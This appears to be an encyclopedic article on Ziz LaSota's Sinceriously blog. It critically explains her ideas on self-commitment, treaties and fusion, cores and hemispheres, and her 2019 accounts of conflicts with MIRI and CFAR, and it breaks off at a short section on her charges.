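# The Sinceriously blog by Ziz: publication history, main posts and vocabulary

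## The author, the setting and the first posts on motivation, 2016–2017

Sinceriously was the personal blog of Ziz LaSota, who wrote there as Ziz from about 2016 to 2019. The first posts were about motivation, particularly how people try to make themselves work and why forcing themselves tends to fail. *The Zizians*, a website hostile to the circle around her, also describes the blog as starting out as a self-improvement column on motivation and habits. Ziz then developed a moral psychology with its own vocabulary. Her last long posts were autobiographical, and in them she made accusations against two organisations she had once hoped to help.

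Ziz took her name from a character in *Worm*, a superhero novel serialised online. She finished a degree in computer engineering at the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, interned at NASA, and began but did not complete a master's at the University of Illinois. She then moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The rationalist community is a network of readers and groups around the website LessWrong who care about reasoning well and about the risks of artificial intelligence. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good.

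Two organisations mattered most to her. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, worked on making advanced AI safe. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which Anna Salamon co-founded, ran workshops on reasoning and on AI risk. People in this community who thought that the future of the world might depend on a small amount of research had a strong reason to get more work done, and many of them shared techniques for it.

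The early posts came out of that exchange. In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character* (2026), Gwen Danielson recalls discussing the ideas with Ziz after they met at LessWrong meetups in Berkeley in 2016. Danielson describes the posts as partly a continuation of CFAR's ideals and partly a rebuttal of a "self-extortion mindset" then common in the community. Danielson was a friend of Ziz and wrote this ten years later, but the account fits the posts.

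The surviving copies of the early posts have no publication dates, so the years in this list are approximate. The first two groups were online by 2018, when an essayist on LessWrong discussed them.

- About 2016–2017, on motivation: "Self-Blackmail", *Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear*, *Treaties vs Fusion* and "Fusion".
- By 2018, on coordination and power: "DRM'd Ontology", *Schelling Reach*, *Schelling Orders* and *Justice*.
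- 22 April 2018: Ziz adds a note to *Treaties vs Fusion* restricting whom the method will work for.
- Up to 2019: the posts on core and structure, undeath, and good and nongood people.
- 2019: the long autobiographical posts, among them "Rationalist Fleet" and "Net Negative", with the charges against MIRI and CFAR.

### The commitment file

"Self-Blackmail" is about a technique that Ziz had used on herself and given up. She kept a file for commitments, and if she ever failed to carry one out, the file would lose its power forever.

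A single failure would make the file useless because Ziz believes it would, which she calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. If she broke a commitment and went on using the file successfully, she would have proved to herself that failure has no consequences, and the next entry would bind her no more than any other good intention. Since breaking one commitment would mean losing every future use of the file, a person will do an unpleasant task today to avoid that loss.

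The penalty for breaking any commitment is also the same: losing the file. Each added commitment is another chance to lose it, and the penalty is no greater when the hardest commitment falls due. The technique is therefore most reliable for a few easy commitments, and Ziz demanded much more of it.

She used the file to get more work done, and found that it divided her into a commander, who made the hard decisions in advance, and the commanded, who did the suffering but had the comfort of knowing that the plan was sound and that choosing wisely was somebody else's job. As the commanded, she could be fairly short-sighted and things would still work out. This lasted about half a year, until she put too much on the file with too tight a deadline and failed. Afterwards she was "cursed to be making hard decisions all the time", which she thought had improved her decisions.

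Ziz objects to the technique of binding oneself in advance because the self who plans lacks some of the information that the later self will have. The usual defence is that the planner is wiser, since people overvalue whatever is close at hand. Ziz grants that this bias exists but denies that it is the only difference between the two selves. Her example is a graduate student who can't get started on work assigned by a thesis advisor. The student may call this *akrasia*, the Greek word that rationalists use for acting against one's better judgement. But perhaps the advisor is bad for the student and the degree isn't worth it, and the student only grasps this when faced with the work. A commitment made in advance can't take that knowledge into account. Ziz says that this happened to her and that she classed it as procrastination.

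The argument shows that reluctance sometimes reflects something the person knows, but not how often. The frequency surely depends on whether the person is reluctant to do something like a doctoral programme or something like a dental appointment.

She then turns to Beeminder, a service that charges its users money when they miss goals they have set. She thinks it is far better designed than her file but relies on the same threat. A user who lies to the service about meeting a goal either destroys its hold over them or discovers that lying has no consequences, which means it never had a hold. Unlike her file, Beeminder lets people buy their way back in after a failure, so the arrangement can go on for years, which Ziz thinks makes it worse. Each time, she argues, users practise being blackmailed and suppressing their ability to ask what they want, what they have, and how to use what they have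 to get what they want.

Beeminder responded to this kind of charge in a blog post that its *best of* page dates to 23 June 2022. A user had tried to recommend the service to someone who called it self-blackmail and said that it degrades trust in one's future self. The post's writer replied that multiple selves "aren't exactly a thing" and that the service isn't necessarily about punishment. The writer then put the question to the language model GPT-3, which generated the answer that keeping commitments can rebuild trust in one's future self. This answers the complaint about trust but doesn't address Ziz's complaint about information, since a person can trust their future self completely and still have set the wrong goal.

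### Treaties and fusion

Ziz disagrees with a respectable theory of willpower, which the psychiatrist George Ainslie sets out in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). Ainslie treats willpower as bargaining between a person's selves at different times. He starts from the observation that people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. In a common formula, a reward of size A that is D days away feels worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience.

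For example, suppose k is 1 and someone resolves to exercise twice a week. An evening on the sofa is worth 5 at the time. A workout is worth 10, but the benefit arrives three days later. Ten days ahead, the sofa feels worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and the workout 10/14, or about 0.71, so the person sincerely plans to exercise. When the evening arrives, the sofa feels worth 5 and the workout 10/4, or 2.5, so the person now prefers the sofa despite having learned nothing new.

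Ainslie's solution is to stop seeing the evening as a single choice. If skipping today ends the whole resolution, the sofa has to outweigh today's workout and all the later ones. In this example, the tired self chooses exercise once it believes that a lapse would forfeit the next seventeen sessions, or about eight and a half weeks' worth. The resolution needs a clear rule, such as "two sessions every week, whatever happens", because a vague one lets each self argue that tonight doesn't count. The threat also has to be believable, which is why some people punish themselves for lapses.

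Ziz calls this a treaty, meaning conflicting aims held together by rules and threats. Her file was an extreme example. In week four, our exerciser is busy and tired and goes anyway, so the treaty has worked. But it produces two sessions every week, even when the exerciser has a sore knee, or has a free week and would have enjoyed four.

Ziz illustrates this insensitivity in *Treaties vs Fusion* with a man called Trent, who consists of two subagents. Subagent A wants as many apples as possible and B as many berries, and neither ever tires of its fruit. Trent has a dollar, and today 50 cents buys either 1000 apples or one berry. If the two have equal bargaining power, Trent spends half on each and comes home with 1000 apples and one berry. The price doesn't affect how he divides the money, because the split depends only on what each side can threaten. The treaty is still better than anarchy,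 since A doesn't seize control on the way to the berry shop, but each side regards the money spent on the other's fruit as wasted.

Suppose that neither side knows which fruit will be cheap, and that the odds are even. Under the treaty, each side expects half of 1000 plus half of 1, or 500.5 pieces of its own fruit. If Trent instead spends the whole dollar on whichever fruit is cheap, each side expects half of 2000, or 1000 pieces, so both do better. Ziz calls the Trent who simply maximises apples plus berries a fusion. His aims have become exchangeable, so he can trade one for the other without tracking how much each has received.

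The result doesn't depend on even odds. If apples are the cheap fruit with probability p, A expects 1000p + (1 − p) apples under the treaty and 2000p under fusion, so fusion is better for A whenever p is above 1 in 1001. A should therefore agree to fuse even when berries are very likely to be the cheap fruit. But A has to agree before the prices are known. Once A knows that berries are a thousand for 50 cents, A gets nothing from fusion and one apple from the treaty. The argument for fusing therefore requires A to decide in advance and keep to the decision, which is the problem that treaties exist to solve.

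The exercise example has the same problem. A fused exerciser has no quota. They treat health, rest and work as parts of one purpose, and each evening they judge what a session would be worth that week. They might rest because of a sore knee, or exercise four times in a free week. Missing an evening breaks no rule, so it doesn't undermine their resolve. But this works only if they give next month's health its full weight when they are tired. If they weigh the options as Ainslie says, with the sofa at 5 and exercise at 2.5, they will stay on the sofa tonight and again on Thursday, with no rule to stop them.

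Ziz writes in *Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear* that changing oneself successfully takes "trustworthy sincere intent" to pursue one's own values, whatever they are. She promises to show readers how to build this in pieces, beginning with how not to do it. *Treaties vs Fusion* also ends by asking how and putting off the answer. In her note of April 2018, Ziz narrowed the promise. She now believed that she knew exactly why fusion worked for her and which class of people it would work for, and that it would not work for most. She would not give details for the time being. These beliefs probably drew on her later theory of the core, the part of a person that in her view never changes. A reader who tried the method in 2018 and failed could not tell whether the method was wrong or they were the wrong kind of person.

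She also thought that treaties were everywhere. When people said they needed to play so that they could work harder afterwards, Ziz took this as a work subagent and a play subagent dividing up the week. Her test was whether the division changed with the stakes. Someone working for the future of the stars ought to care how many stars there are and how likely they are to tip the balance. If their hours stay the same whatever the answers, the division is a treaty. The test is good in principle, but a person with a single goal would also need rest, and so might keep fairly steady hours without any treaty.

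### Schelling reach and "DRM'd Ontology"

Bright lines work within one person for the same reason they work between people. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who need to coordinate but cannot talk will pick whatever option stands out to all of them, which is called a Schelling point.

Ziz explores the idea in *Schelling Reach* through a game. Two players each name a sum of money without communicating, and they each get that amount if the sums match and nothing if they don't. When she first encountered the game, one player said a million dollars and another said a trillion. Ziz, speaking last, also said a trillion. She had ruled out the gigantic numbers that mathematicians like because money stops meaning anything at that scale. She then reasoned that people who want to save the world have a use for more than a million, and that each increase leads to another until they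 reach a trillion, because a quadrillion is obscure. The other player who said a trillion told her that he had followed the same main steps. Someone she tried the game with later said $100.

She uses "Schelling reach" to mean how far people can carry a chain of thought like this before it breaks down. The more thinking they can count on from each other, the better the outcomes they can agree on. The story is weak evidence of her own reach, since one answer out of three matched hers. The concept is still useful, and it explains why treaties are crude, since parties with little reach can only agree on simple rules.

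*Schelling Orders* applies it to power. In a tribe of twenty, any nineteen could enslave the last one, and then eighteen could enslave the next. The process stops only when enough of the remaining members see that one more step would doom them. Ziz says her old commitment mechanism was an order of this kind. If she allowed one exception in the file, there would be no obvious place for the exceptions to end.

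*Justice* applies the same reasoning to law. A judge who calculated the ideal punishment for each case could sell favours without being caught, because the method would be too complicated for anyone to check. "An eye for an eye" is worse in theory but harder to corrupt. Ziz later retracted parts of the post in its comments, where she rejected, among other things, harming people to get positive contributions out of them. That objection is close to her original complaint about the file.

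"DRM'd Ontology" extends this struggle to language. DRM, or digital rights management, is software that restricts what buyers can do with a product, and an ontology here is a person's set of concepts. Ziz argues that concepts can carry similar restrictions because people bend the meanings of words to favour their own side. Others adopt the bent meanings along with the words, until some thoughts become hard to have at all. This is a fair warning about political speech, but it also gives readers a standing reason to distrust any ordinary word that counts against Ziz's theory. That became more important as she replaced more ordinary words with her own.

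### How rationalists took the ideas

At the time, people on LessWrong read the posts as psychology worth arguing with. The 2018 essay on the posts advised readers to start Ziz's blog from the beginning, and LessWrong's editors featured it. The essay used her terms "treaty" and "fusion" for lack of better ones. It also grouped her with Nate Soares of MIRI, who had written a long series against motivating oneself by guilt, and with others in the Bay Area who recommended something similar in conversation.

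Fusion puzzled the essayist because it seemed that it should not work. In game theory, a stable arrangement between parties with different aims is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by departing from it alone. The familiar way to maintain an equilibrium is to punish whoever departs, and Ainslie's account of willpower fits that pattern well. Yet some people seemed to rely on trust between their parts, with no apparent punishment, and the essayist had the impression that they got more done. Nobody had measured this, and the causation could run the other way, since people whose aims hardly conflict will find it easy both to work and to trust themselves.

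One point from the discussion strengthens Ziz's case. If someone motivates themselves with threats, recovery from a collapsed treaty has to be slow and painful, because an easy recovery would show that the threat was empty. A fused person can start again the next morning. Another suggestion was that people use the same mental machinery to deal with themselves and with others, so someone who gives up internal treaties may become worse at keeping treaties with other people. One commenter thought that both styles work, for different people, which is close to what Ziz wrote in her note that April.

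In 2025, after prosecutors had linked associates of Ziz to several killings and she was in the news, a LessWrong writer who had once talked with her about self-blackmail went back to the post and mostly agreed with it. The writer thought that ambitious self-commitments are a mistake and that Ziz's file failed because she tried to get the maximum out of it, but that light commitments can be fine. The writer's example was a rule to record every use of nicotine, with no promise to use less. The rule is easy to keep, so it seldom threatens the habit of keeping rules, and it provides information.

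The writer also defended binding agreements between different people. Perfect mutual understanding might in theory replace a car rental contract, but it would take far too much thought, and a contract takes little.

For larger personal aims, Ziz proposed committing by investing. Someone who wanted to exercise would look for a purchase that made sense only if they did, such as a home gym, instead of making a resolution. They would buy the equipment only if they expected to use it and if buying and using it, cost included, was better than doing nothing. Otherwise they would reconsider. The money they might waste was a risk to weigh beforehand, not a punishment for failing to exercise.

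A gym in the next room changes the choice itself, because a workout that needs no journey is easier to start on a tired evening, while threats leave the evening as unpleasant as it was. But answering the first question requires an honest forecast of one's own behaviour, and people are bad at those. A commenter noted that gyms are said to make much of their money from members who pay for a year and come about three times. Buying the membership feels like progress, so people get the reward before they do any exercise. The same commenter thought that a home gym was financial blackmail too, and suggested starting with bodyweight exercises and perhaps $100 of equipment.

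## Core, structure, undeath, spectral sight, good and nongood: what the terms mean

In her April 2018 note, Ziz wrote that fusion would work only for a certain class of people. Her later posts give a theory of who those people might be. According to this theory, a fixed part of each person, the core, sets their aims, and only a small minority of cores can act wholeheartedly for anyone else. Most of her later vocabulary is about cores.

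### Core and structure

*The Zizians*, a critic's summary, gives the plainest definitions of core and structure, though not in Ziz's own wording. By its account, the core chooses a person's strategy, and structure is whatever follows from that choice, such as skills, habits and identity. It also claims that nobody can change their core.

Two doctors with the same training could have different cores, even if nobody could tell them apart on an ordinary day. The first has a core that wants security. He learns anatomy, gets used to night shifts and comes to think of himself as someone who helps people, and all of that is structure. If an easier route to security turned up, he would leave medicine and stop thinking of himself that way. The second has a core that cares about the patients, so she would look for another way to help them if the hospital closed.

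This gives Ziz another reason to distrust willpower. Her commitment file could train her habits, but in this theory habits are only structure, and a person whose core wants something else will eventually go back to pursuing that.

In Ziz's view, the core is also what matters morally. She uses "person" to mean an animal's core, so an ant may be a person. *The Zizians* quotes a passage from her autobiographical post *Net Negative* in which she recalls killing four ants in a bathtub so that she could shower before work. She didn't know whether ants had feelings, but she still counted killing them as the deaths of four people. She decided that turning up unwashed would make the world worse, given what she thought her work might affect.

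### Spectral sight and the undead

In Ziz's scheme, everything visible about a person is structure, so she needed another way to get at the core. She claimed to be able to see the core's motives behind what people say and do, and called this "spectral sight". Everyone does a little of this, for instance when they notice that a friend's excuses don't match his behaviour. Ziz's claim is much stronger, because she took a reading of the core to be a judgment of what someone permanently is.

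The undead types classify what a person sees with spectral sight. They are metaphors for how people live on after a kind of inner death, and Ziz introduced them in posts such as "Aliveness" and "Vampires and More Undeath". A LessWrong reader of "Aliveness" complained that "alive" already had too many meanings, but found the post easier to use as an extended metaphor about being alive, dead or undead in various ways.

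Another reader of that post suggested a more cheerful picture, in which good outcomes are an island in a sea of possible worlds and one's job is to enlarge the island while imagining living on it. Ziz answered that this kind of reframing turns off part of the mind. She compared facing the bad news to going through a gate. In her account, people who refuse to go through think they are right to refuse. Those who do go through feel they have destroyed hope for nothing, until they rebuild their minds around the fuller view. The inner death seems to be something like this loss of hope. But her answer would explain a reader's disagreement equally well if the reader were right.

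*The Zizians* defines "vampires" as Ziz's enemies and "zombies" as the unenlightened mass of humanity, which makes the terms sound like little more than insults. Ziz uses "revenant" more specifically in *Net Negative*. She thought that the people trying to save the world from AI lacked a quality she calls "actually trying", and that revenants have it. In folklore, a revenant comes back from the dead, often to finish something. Ziz saw herself in similar terms in 2016, as "inhumanly determined basically all the time", feeling terrible throughout, and in pain from having partly given up her humanity.

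### The borrowings from fiction

Danielson recalls that Ziz always tended to express her ideas through fiction she knew well, and that the "light side sith" of *Star Wars* came up often. The Jedi serve the light side of a power called the Force and distrust strong feeling, while the Sith serve the dark side and draw strength from anger. A light side Sith would use the Sith's methods for good ends. Ziz did hold on to pain, grief and anger because she thought they made her more effective than pleasant emotions did. In *Net Negative*, though, she calls this a related fact about herself and not her main definition of the dark side, which was freedom from outside morality.

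Danielson remembers long conversations about Contessa and Doctor Mother, two characters in *Worm*, the serial from which Ziz also took her name. They help run a secret organisation that does terrible things to people in the hope of saving humanity, and Contessa's power shows her every step towards a goal. Ziz was also, half ironically, looking for "Frostmournes". Frostmourne is a cursed sword in the *Warcraft* games. A prince takes it up to save his people, but he loses his soul and destroys the kingdom he meant to protect.

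These references give a word a lot of meaning for readers who know the stories. They also bring in a guarantee that real life doesn't supply, because a novelist can ensure that what a character sees in people's souls is true.

### From rejecting morality to claiming "good"

"My Journey to the Dark Side" contains what is probably Ziz's most notorious advice: "Reject morality. Never do the right thing because it's the right thing." She tells readers not to even ask what the right thing is, except to predict what other people will think. But she also tells them to keep whatever feeling first made them care about doing right, and to let it express itself in some way other than following a moral rule.

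This is the argument for fusion again. Someone who behaves well to avoid condemnation is keeping a treaty with society. Ziz wants people to act directly on what they care about. Suppose a host serves lamb to a guest who minds what happened to the animal. Ordinary morality permits eating it, and good manners more or less require it. A guest who follows Ziz's advice ignores both and doesn't eat the lamb.

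LessWrong readers disagreed about how to interpret the passage. One quoted it as evidence that the blog was openly evil. Another disagreed, and thought Ziz was saying something more like that society's idea of good is corrupt, so people should free themselves from society's way of seeing. The second reading fits the text better. The reader who offered it still advised people to stay away from the worldview, because several of those involved had killed themselves or ended up worse off.

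*Net Negative* describes how far Ziz was willing to take this. She wondered what power good people could have that evil people couldn't use, and considered self-sacrifice. But people who expect to go to heaven will sacrifice themselves too. She likened heaven to honour, meaning the approval of society's morality, and concluded that she could go further than such believers because she would also give up honour and accept a high chance of prison. This may well have been true of her, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a plan is good, since a fanatic with a terrible plan can be just as willing to be hated.

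Ziz had said that "good" and "right" were values outside any single person, but she later began to call her own values "good". "What a turnabout", she wrote. She explained that her values turned out to match the word as well as one can expect of language. If other people thought that eating animals was fine and built that into "good", she would not give up the word to them or keep describing herself as a villain, as she used to.

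The two positions are partly compatible. A kind person can help a neighbour without asking what kindness requires, and "kind" still describes them correctly. Similarly, a good core could act from its own concern for others, never consult morality, and still be correctly called good. If that were all Ziz meant by "good", the two positions would be consistent.

Ziz also claimed that the word "good", as people ordinarily use it, already belonged to values like hers. But a word's meaning depends on everyone who speaks the language, and most of them eat meat and don't think this stops them from being good. Ziz dismissed their usage as deception, so she was appealing to a shared standard while deciding for herself whose usage counted.

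A commenter on LessWrong argued that this can affect readers because most people vaguely want to be good but have no exact definition of it. If they accept a new definition, they start wanting whatever it describes, without any further argument. The commenter had never dealt with Ziz and thought the trick depended on exhaustion and social pressure, so someone reading the blog alone could stop.

*The Zizians* reports that Ziz's circle thought morality was simple, that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had already settled it, and that it required strict veganism. Bentham thought animals mattered because they could suffer, but in the same passage he accepted killing them for food.

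Telling everyone to reject morality also poses a practical problem, because if most cores care fully only about their own survival and their children, morality may be what makes most people tolerable to live with. Ziz discusses such people in "Neutral and Evil". The title comes from the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which sorts characters as good, neutral or evil and as lawful or chaotic. She writes that an evil person is typically a neutral person who has become better at getting what they want and no longer needs to believe their own propaganda. The two therefore differ in skill and self-deception, but apparently not in their cores.

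She recommends that readers who recognise themselves aim for "lawful evil" and focus on staying able to coordinate with others, or, in the terms of her early posts, on keeping their treaties. This helps explain the 2018 note, because on her theory fusing the parts of a nongood person would only produce a more effective nongood person.

### Two cores in each head

Ziz later argued that everyone has two cores, one for each hemisphere of the brain. Some of her own definitions survive in *Two hemispheres*, a LessWrong essay that quotes her glossary and argues against the theory. She wrote that each hemisphere has "a full set of almost all the evolved adaptations constituting human mind" and can have its own values and gender. In her account, the two are often the main obstacle to each other's thinking, and often want to kill each other.

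According to the glossary, good left hemispheres lean towards consequentialism, the view that results decide what is right, while good right hemispheres, which it calls very common among animal rights people, lean towards "praxis", meaning direct practice. Since each hemisphere can be good or nongood and male or female, there are sixteen combinations. According to *The Zizians*, members of the circle named each half, and Ziz's were Xalis on the left and Yanrae on the right.

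*The Zizians* is also the source for what makes a core good. A nongood core has a filter that allows full agency only when it detects a matter of survival or offspring. Sometimes the filter breaks, and the resulting core can apply full agency to anybody's problems. In this account, goodness is a fault in a mechanism that evolved for another purpose. Such a narrow filter would be a surprising product of evolution, though, because biologists have well-supported explanations of how natural selection can also favour helping siblings and partners who are likely to help in return.

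*The Zizians* also reports that, in this scheme, about 95% of people are nongood, about 5% are single good, meaning they have one good core, and 0.25% are double good. Only the double good can act for others with their full agency. The critic adds that Ziz seems to believe that whether one core is good doesn't depend on the other.

These numbers can't all be right as shares of the population, because they add up to 100.25%. Rounding could explain the excess, but assuming the cores are independent creates a bigger problem. If each core is good with probability p, both are good with probability p² and exactly one is good with probability 2p(1 − p), so the results depend on what the 5% refers to.

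| What the 5% counts | Chance that a given core is good | No good core | Single good | Double good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good cores | 5% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| Single good people | 2.57% | 94.93% | 5% | 0.07% |
| People with at least one good core | 2.53% | 95% | 4.94% | 0.06% |

Only the first row gives a quarter of one percent, so 5% is presumably the rate for cores. In that case, single good people make up 9.5% of the population, almost twice the reported share. Either Ziz or her critic probably switched from counting cores to counting people.

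The 0.25% figure looks like it came from squaring 5% rather than from counting people. A survey would need about 1,200 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one double good person at that rate. Squaring also assumes that the two hemispheres' cores are independent, which is hard to believe because both hemispheres have the same genes and the same childhood. If 5% of cores were good and good cores always came in pairs, 5% of people would be double good, twenty times the 0.25% figure, and nobody would be single good.

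### The case from the brain

Part of the evidence for the theory was introspective. In *Net Negative* Ziz describes deciding to help steer the world's future, however unqualified she was. The decision seemed to take hold of her mind from a "fabric of space" inside her that she hadn't known about, and many confusing considerations dissolved at once. People have experiences like this, and it may be where her sense of a core came from, but it can't show that the core is permanent or that there are two of them.

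Members of the circle also claimed that a sleep practice could separate the hemispheres, so that each showed its own character. *Two hemispheres* attributes the reported effects to dissociation caused by tiredness and social pressure. In its account, people who expect to find a good self and a bad self divide their own traits to match. The essay presents this as a best guess by someone who was not there. Lack of sleep also impairs judgement, so people were less able to assess the theory while they were testing it.

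The best scientific support would come from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the hemispheres. In laboratory tests, when only the right hemisphere receives a picture, such a patient may say they saw nothing while their left hand picks out the object shown. *Two hemispheres* replies that these patients usually keep a single sense of self and a single personality. A defender of Ziz could answer that the talking hemisphere would report a unified self anyway. Still, the tests show the effects of cutting the connection between the hemispheres, which is intact in nearly everyone.

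The essay makes this point with Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain. People who knew him reported that he had changed from responsible to impulsive. It is more plausible that the accident created a new personality out of parts of the old one than that an impulsive Gage had been there all along. The same may be true of whatever surgeons create by cutting the corpus callosum.

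The brain's usual division of labour also counts against Ziz's claim. The main areas for speech and grammar are in the left hemisphere in more than 95% of right-handed people and about 70% of left-handed people. The right hemisphere helps with tone, sarcasm and keeping track of a long story. Arithmetic and geometry also use both hemispheres. If the right hemisphere had nearly all the equipment of a human mind, it should not depend so heavily on the left for speech. Ziz's "almost all" allows for some exceptions, but language is a large one.

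*Two hemispheres* also considers people with dissociative identity disorder, who experience themselves as several personalities. Most have two or three, but some have ten or more. Each personality generally uses both hemispheres, since otherwise it could move only one arm and one leg. A person who feels like two people therefore has no particular reason to assign one to each hemisphere. This doesn't refute Ziz directly, since she could say that the disorder is something else.

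Danielson, who developed hemisphere ideas alongside Ziz, replies that her own theory is unpublished and that others have misrepresented it. That may be true, but nobody can assess it until she publishes the theory. Her reply also doesn't answer criticism of the version in Ziz's glossary, where the claim about two nearly complete minds is in Ziz's own words.

### Reading a core

The claim that cores never change faces a similar problem. Brains change throughout life, through practice as well as injury, and Gage's behaviour reportedly improved in later years, although historians dispute the details. If a defender attributes all of this to structure, then a man's honesty, patience and concern for others can change while his core stays the same, and it is hard to say what the core contributes. According to the theory, good cores come from broken filters, so unless every filter breaks before the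 core is formed, some cores have changed from nongood to good.

A mistaken reading by spectral sight may be hard to detect. If someone with spectral sight calls the second doctor good, and that doctor later abandons her patients for a better-paid job, the person who judged her could admit the error or say that bad structure got in the way of a good core. An explanation is always available for a single good person, because any generous act can be attributed to one hemisphere and any selfish act to the other.

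A sentence by Danielson, from a text about CFAR quoted in *Two hemispheres*, shows the difficulty in practice: "Whatever else [he] says, I know what his right hemisphere's bottom line is." Among rationalists, a bottom line is a conclusion that someone reached before starting to argue for it. People do argue that way, and they can sometimes be caught doing it, but Danielson dismisses in advance anything the man might say in reply.

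Two people who claim spectral sight could test it by reading the same strangers separately, writing down their verdicts and comparing them. They would have to count matches on the good cores, because most verdicts would be "nongood" and two readers who assigned labels at random, at the rates in the first row of the table, would agree about 82% of the time. The readers could also predict what each stranger would do when helping required a sacrifice and nobody was watching.

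Among 10,000 strangers there should be 25 double good people, the rarest type. A reader who was right 95% of the time about everyone would identify about 24 of them but would also mislabel about 499 others as double good, so only about one in 22 of the people given that label would actually be double good.

*The Zizians* alleges that Ziz considered herself double good and told almost everyone she was recruiting that they were single good, which established her moral superiority over them. Under the theory, however, only one in 39 people with any good core should have two, so someone applying it honestly would also tell nearly all promising recruits that they were single good. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show whether Ziz was sincere.

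*Two hemispheres* observes that if Ziz is wholly good and the other person is half good, the theory implies that she is right whenever they disagree. A recruit who objected could not know whether the objection came from their good half, and Ziz was the one offering to tell them.

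## The autobiographical posts of 2019 and the dispute with MIRI and CFAR

In 2016, before she began telling recruits what kind of people they were, Ziz asked a senior figure in AI safety whether her work would do the world more harm than good, and offered to give it up if the answer was yes. Her account of the episode, *Net Negative*, is at the centre of her dispute with MIRI and CFAR.

### The question in "Net Negative"

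The conversations took place at CFAR's Workshop on AI Safety Strategy, where participants were allowed to repeat what people said but not who said it. Ziz therefore calls the main figure Person A, but a commenter she had confided in identifies Person A as Anna Salamon, and Ziz uses the name in her replies. Ziz warns that these are "old frayed" memories, which she tried to refresh by going back to the site, and that she has probably put some events in the wrong order. The following account of the private conversations gives only her side.

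She arrived with a business idea, an app for hiring performers and film crews for pornography. She hoped it would earn money for AI safety and, because pornography was legal, make prostitution legal in practice. Salamon told her that any link with something so disreputable would make the field lose the trust it needed, and that Ziz's motives would become known even if she hid them. Ziz dropped the idea. She also heard that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had warned MIRI early on that deep learning would soon produce powerful AI. Ziz thought DeepMind had very likely made things worse, and she recognised her own determination in him. The lecturers also said that most people entering the field would probably be "net negative", meaning that they would do more harm than good.

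Ziz asked Salamon whether that included her, and Salamon said yes. Ziz slept for most of the day, then made an offer. Salamon and two others Ziz thought qualified would vote, and if at least two of the three judged her net negative, Ziz would leave effective altruism and the rationalist community forever. She would move, probably to Seattle, transition, live an ordinary life and let her old contacts lapse. In return, the judges had to spend at least one full day assessing her. She called this a confident prediction, because she never made promises. She had also considered suicide, but thought she might be obliged to rule it out, since sentiment could otherwise keep the judges from answering honestly.

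Ziz modeled this on the "last judge", an idea she had read in a MIRI paper on coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The last judge is a person who sees a prediction of the future the AI would create and can veto it before the AI acts. Ziz wanted a veto of this kind over herself. But she would not swear an oath limiting what she might do if she stayed, because she thought nearly all the value of her life lay in a small chance of an enormous success.

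In Ziz's account, Salamon thought that Ziz would most likely do slight good, but that the worst possible outcomes outweighed it. A person can be likely to do good and still do harm in expectation. For example, if Ziz had a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm, the expected result would be 0.9 − 2, or −1.1. If the harm were only 5 units, it would be +0.4. Whether the expected result is good or bad depends on the size of a rare disaster, which nobody could have measured in a week of conversations.

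The vote never took place. Salamon suggested that they talk first, and sent Ziz to talk to two other people at the workshop. By the end of the week, Salamon had said that Ziz would probably not be net negative if she took a long course in circling, a group exercise in which people describe how they feel about each other in the moment. Ziz agreed to take one. The answer around which Ziz had offered to rearrange her whole life can't have been very firm if this was enough to reverse it.

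Ziz later saw the week as an attempt to screen out a potential whistleblower. When she had asked what sort of disaster Salamon feared, Salamon said drama that would damage the community, and agreed when Ziz suggested something like miricult.com, a website that accused MIRI's leaders of crimes. This gives the theory some support, but by Ziz's own account she raised the question and proposed the vote herself, and went home having been encouraged to stay.

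### The boats, and Maia Pasek

"Rationalist Fleet" is named after a project that began in January 2017, when Ziz offered to pay the docking fees for Danielson's sailboat if she could live on it. A couple of months later they thought of a small fleet that would house people working on AI safety and effective altruism. High rents pushed such people into corporate jobs, and cheap berths would free up their time.

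The group bought an old tugboat and brought it from Alaska to a harbour south of San Francisco, but they struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it. Boats have costs that newcomers don't foresee, and harbour permits for large ones are hard to get, so the fleet took up much of the time it was supposed to free. Danielson shut the project down in 2019 and turned to designs for recreational vehicles.

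"Rationalist Fleet" also describes quarrels. One was a long conflict between Ziz and a man who shared her home and who, by her account, was abusive. She thought she had a duty not to let him benefit from aggression meant to drive her out. She went to the police, joined others in reporting him to child protection services, and considered sabotaging his car. A commenter on *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon* says that Ziz also describes sincerely threatening to kill Danielson during an argument about money when the two were alone on the water. The commenter acknowledges that Ziz might not call it a threat. Danielson remembers Ziz in those years as kind and committed to finding ways to cooperate, even with people she was cynical about.

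"Good Group and Pasek's Doom" is about Maia Pasek, who wrote guides to mental techniques under the name SquirrelInHell and died by suicide in 2018. Writers disagree about Ziz's part in the death. *The Zizians*, citing an unnamed person "familiar with the matter", alleges that Ziz played a large role, through sessions of the circle's sleep practice that directed Pasek's attention to suicidal impulses. The critic thinks these sessions, Pasek's existing impulses and a long lack of sleep probably led to a breakdown. Ziz wrote that Pasek had not followed the practice correctly.

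A LessWrong reader who had studied Pasek's writing gave a third account, in which Pasek was already divided between a part that demanded total devotion to saving the world and a part that wanted to be happy and feel safe. In the reader's view, Ziz made this conflict worse by treating the first part as good and the second as evil. The reader inferred this from documents, and another person who knew Pasek thought the contact with Ziz had been mostly online, so it remains unclear from these accounts why Pasek died.

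### Three charges

Ziz accused MIRI and CFAR of discriminating against trans women and of neglecting animals in their plans for AI. Ziz also accused MIRI of using donors' money to settle an accusation.

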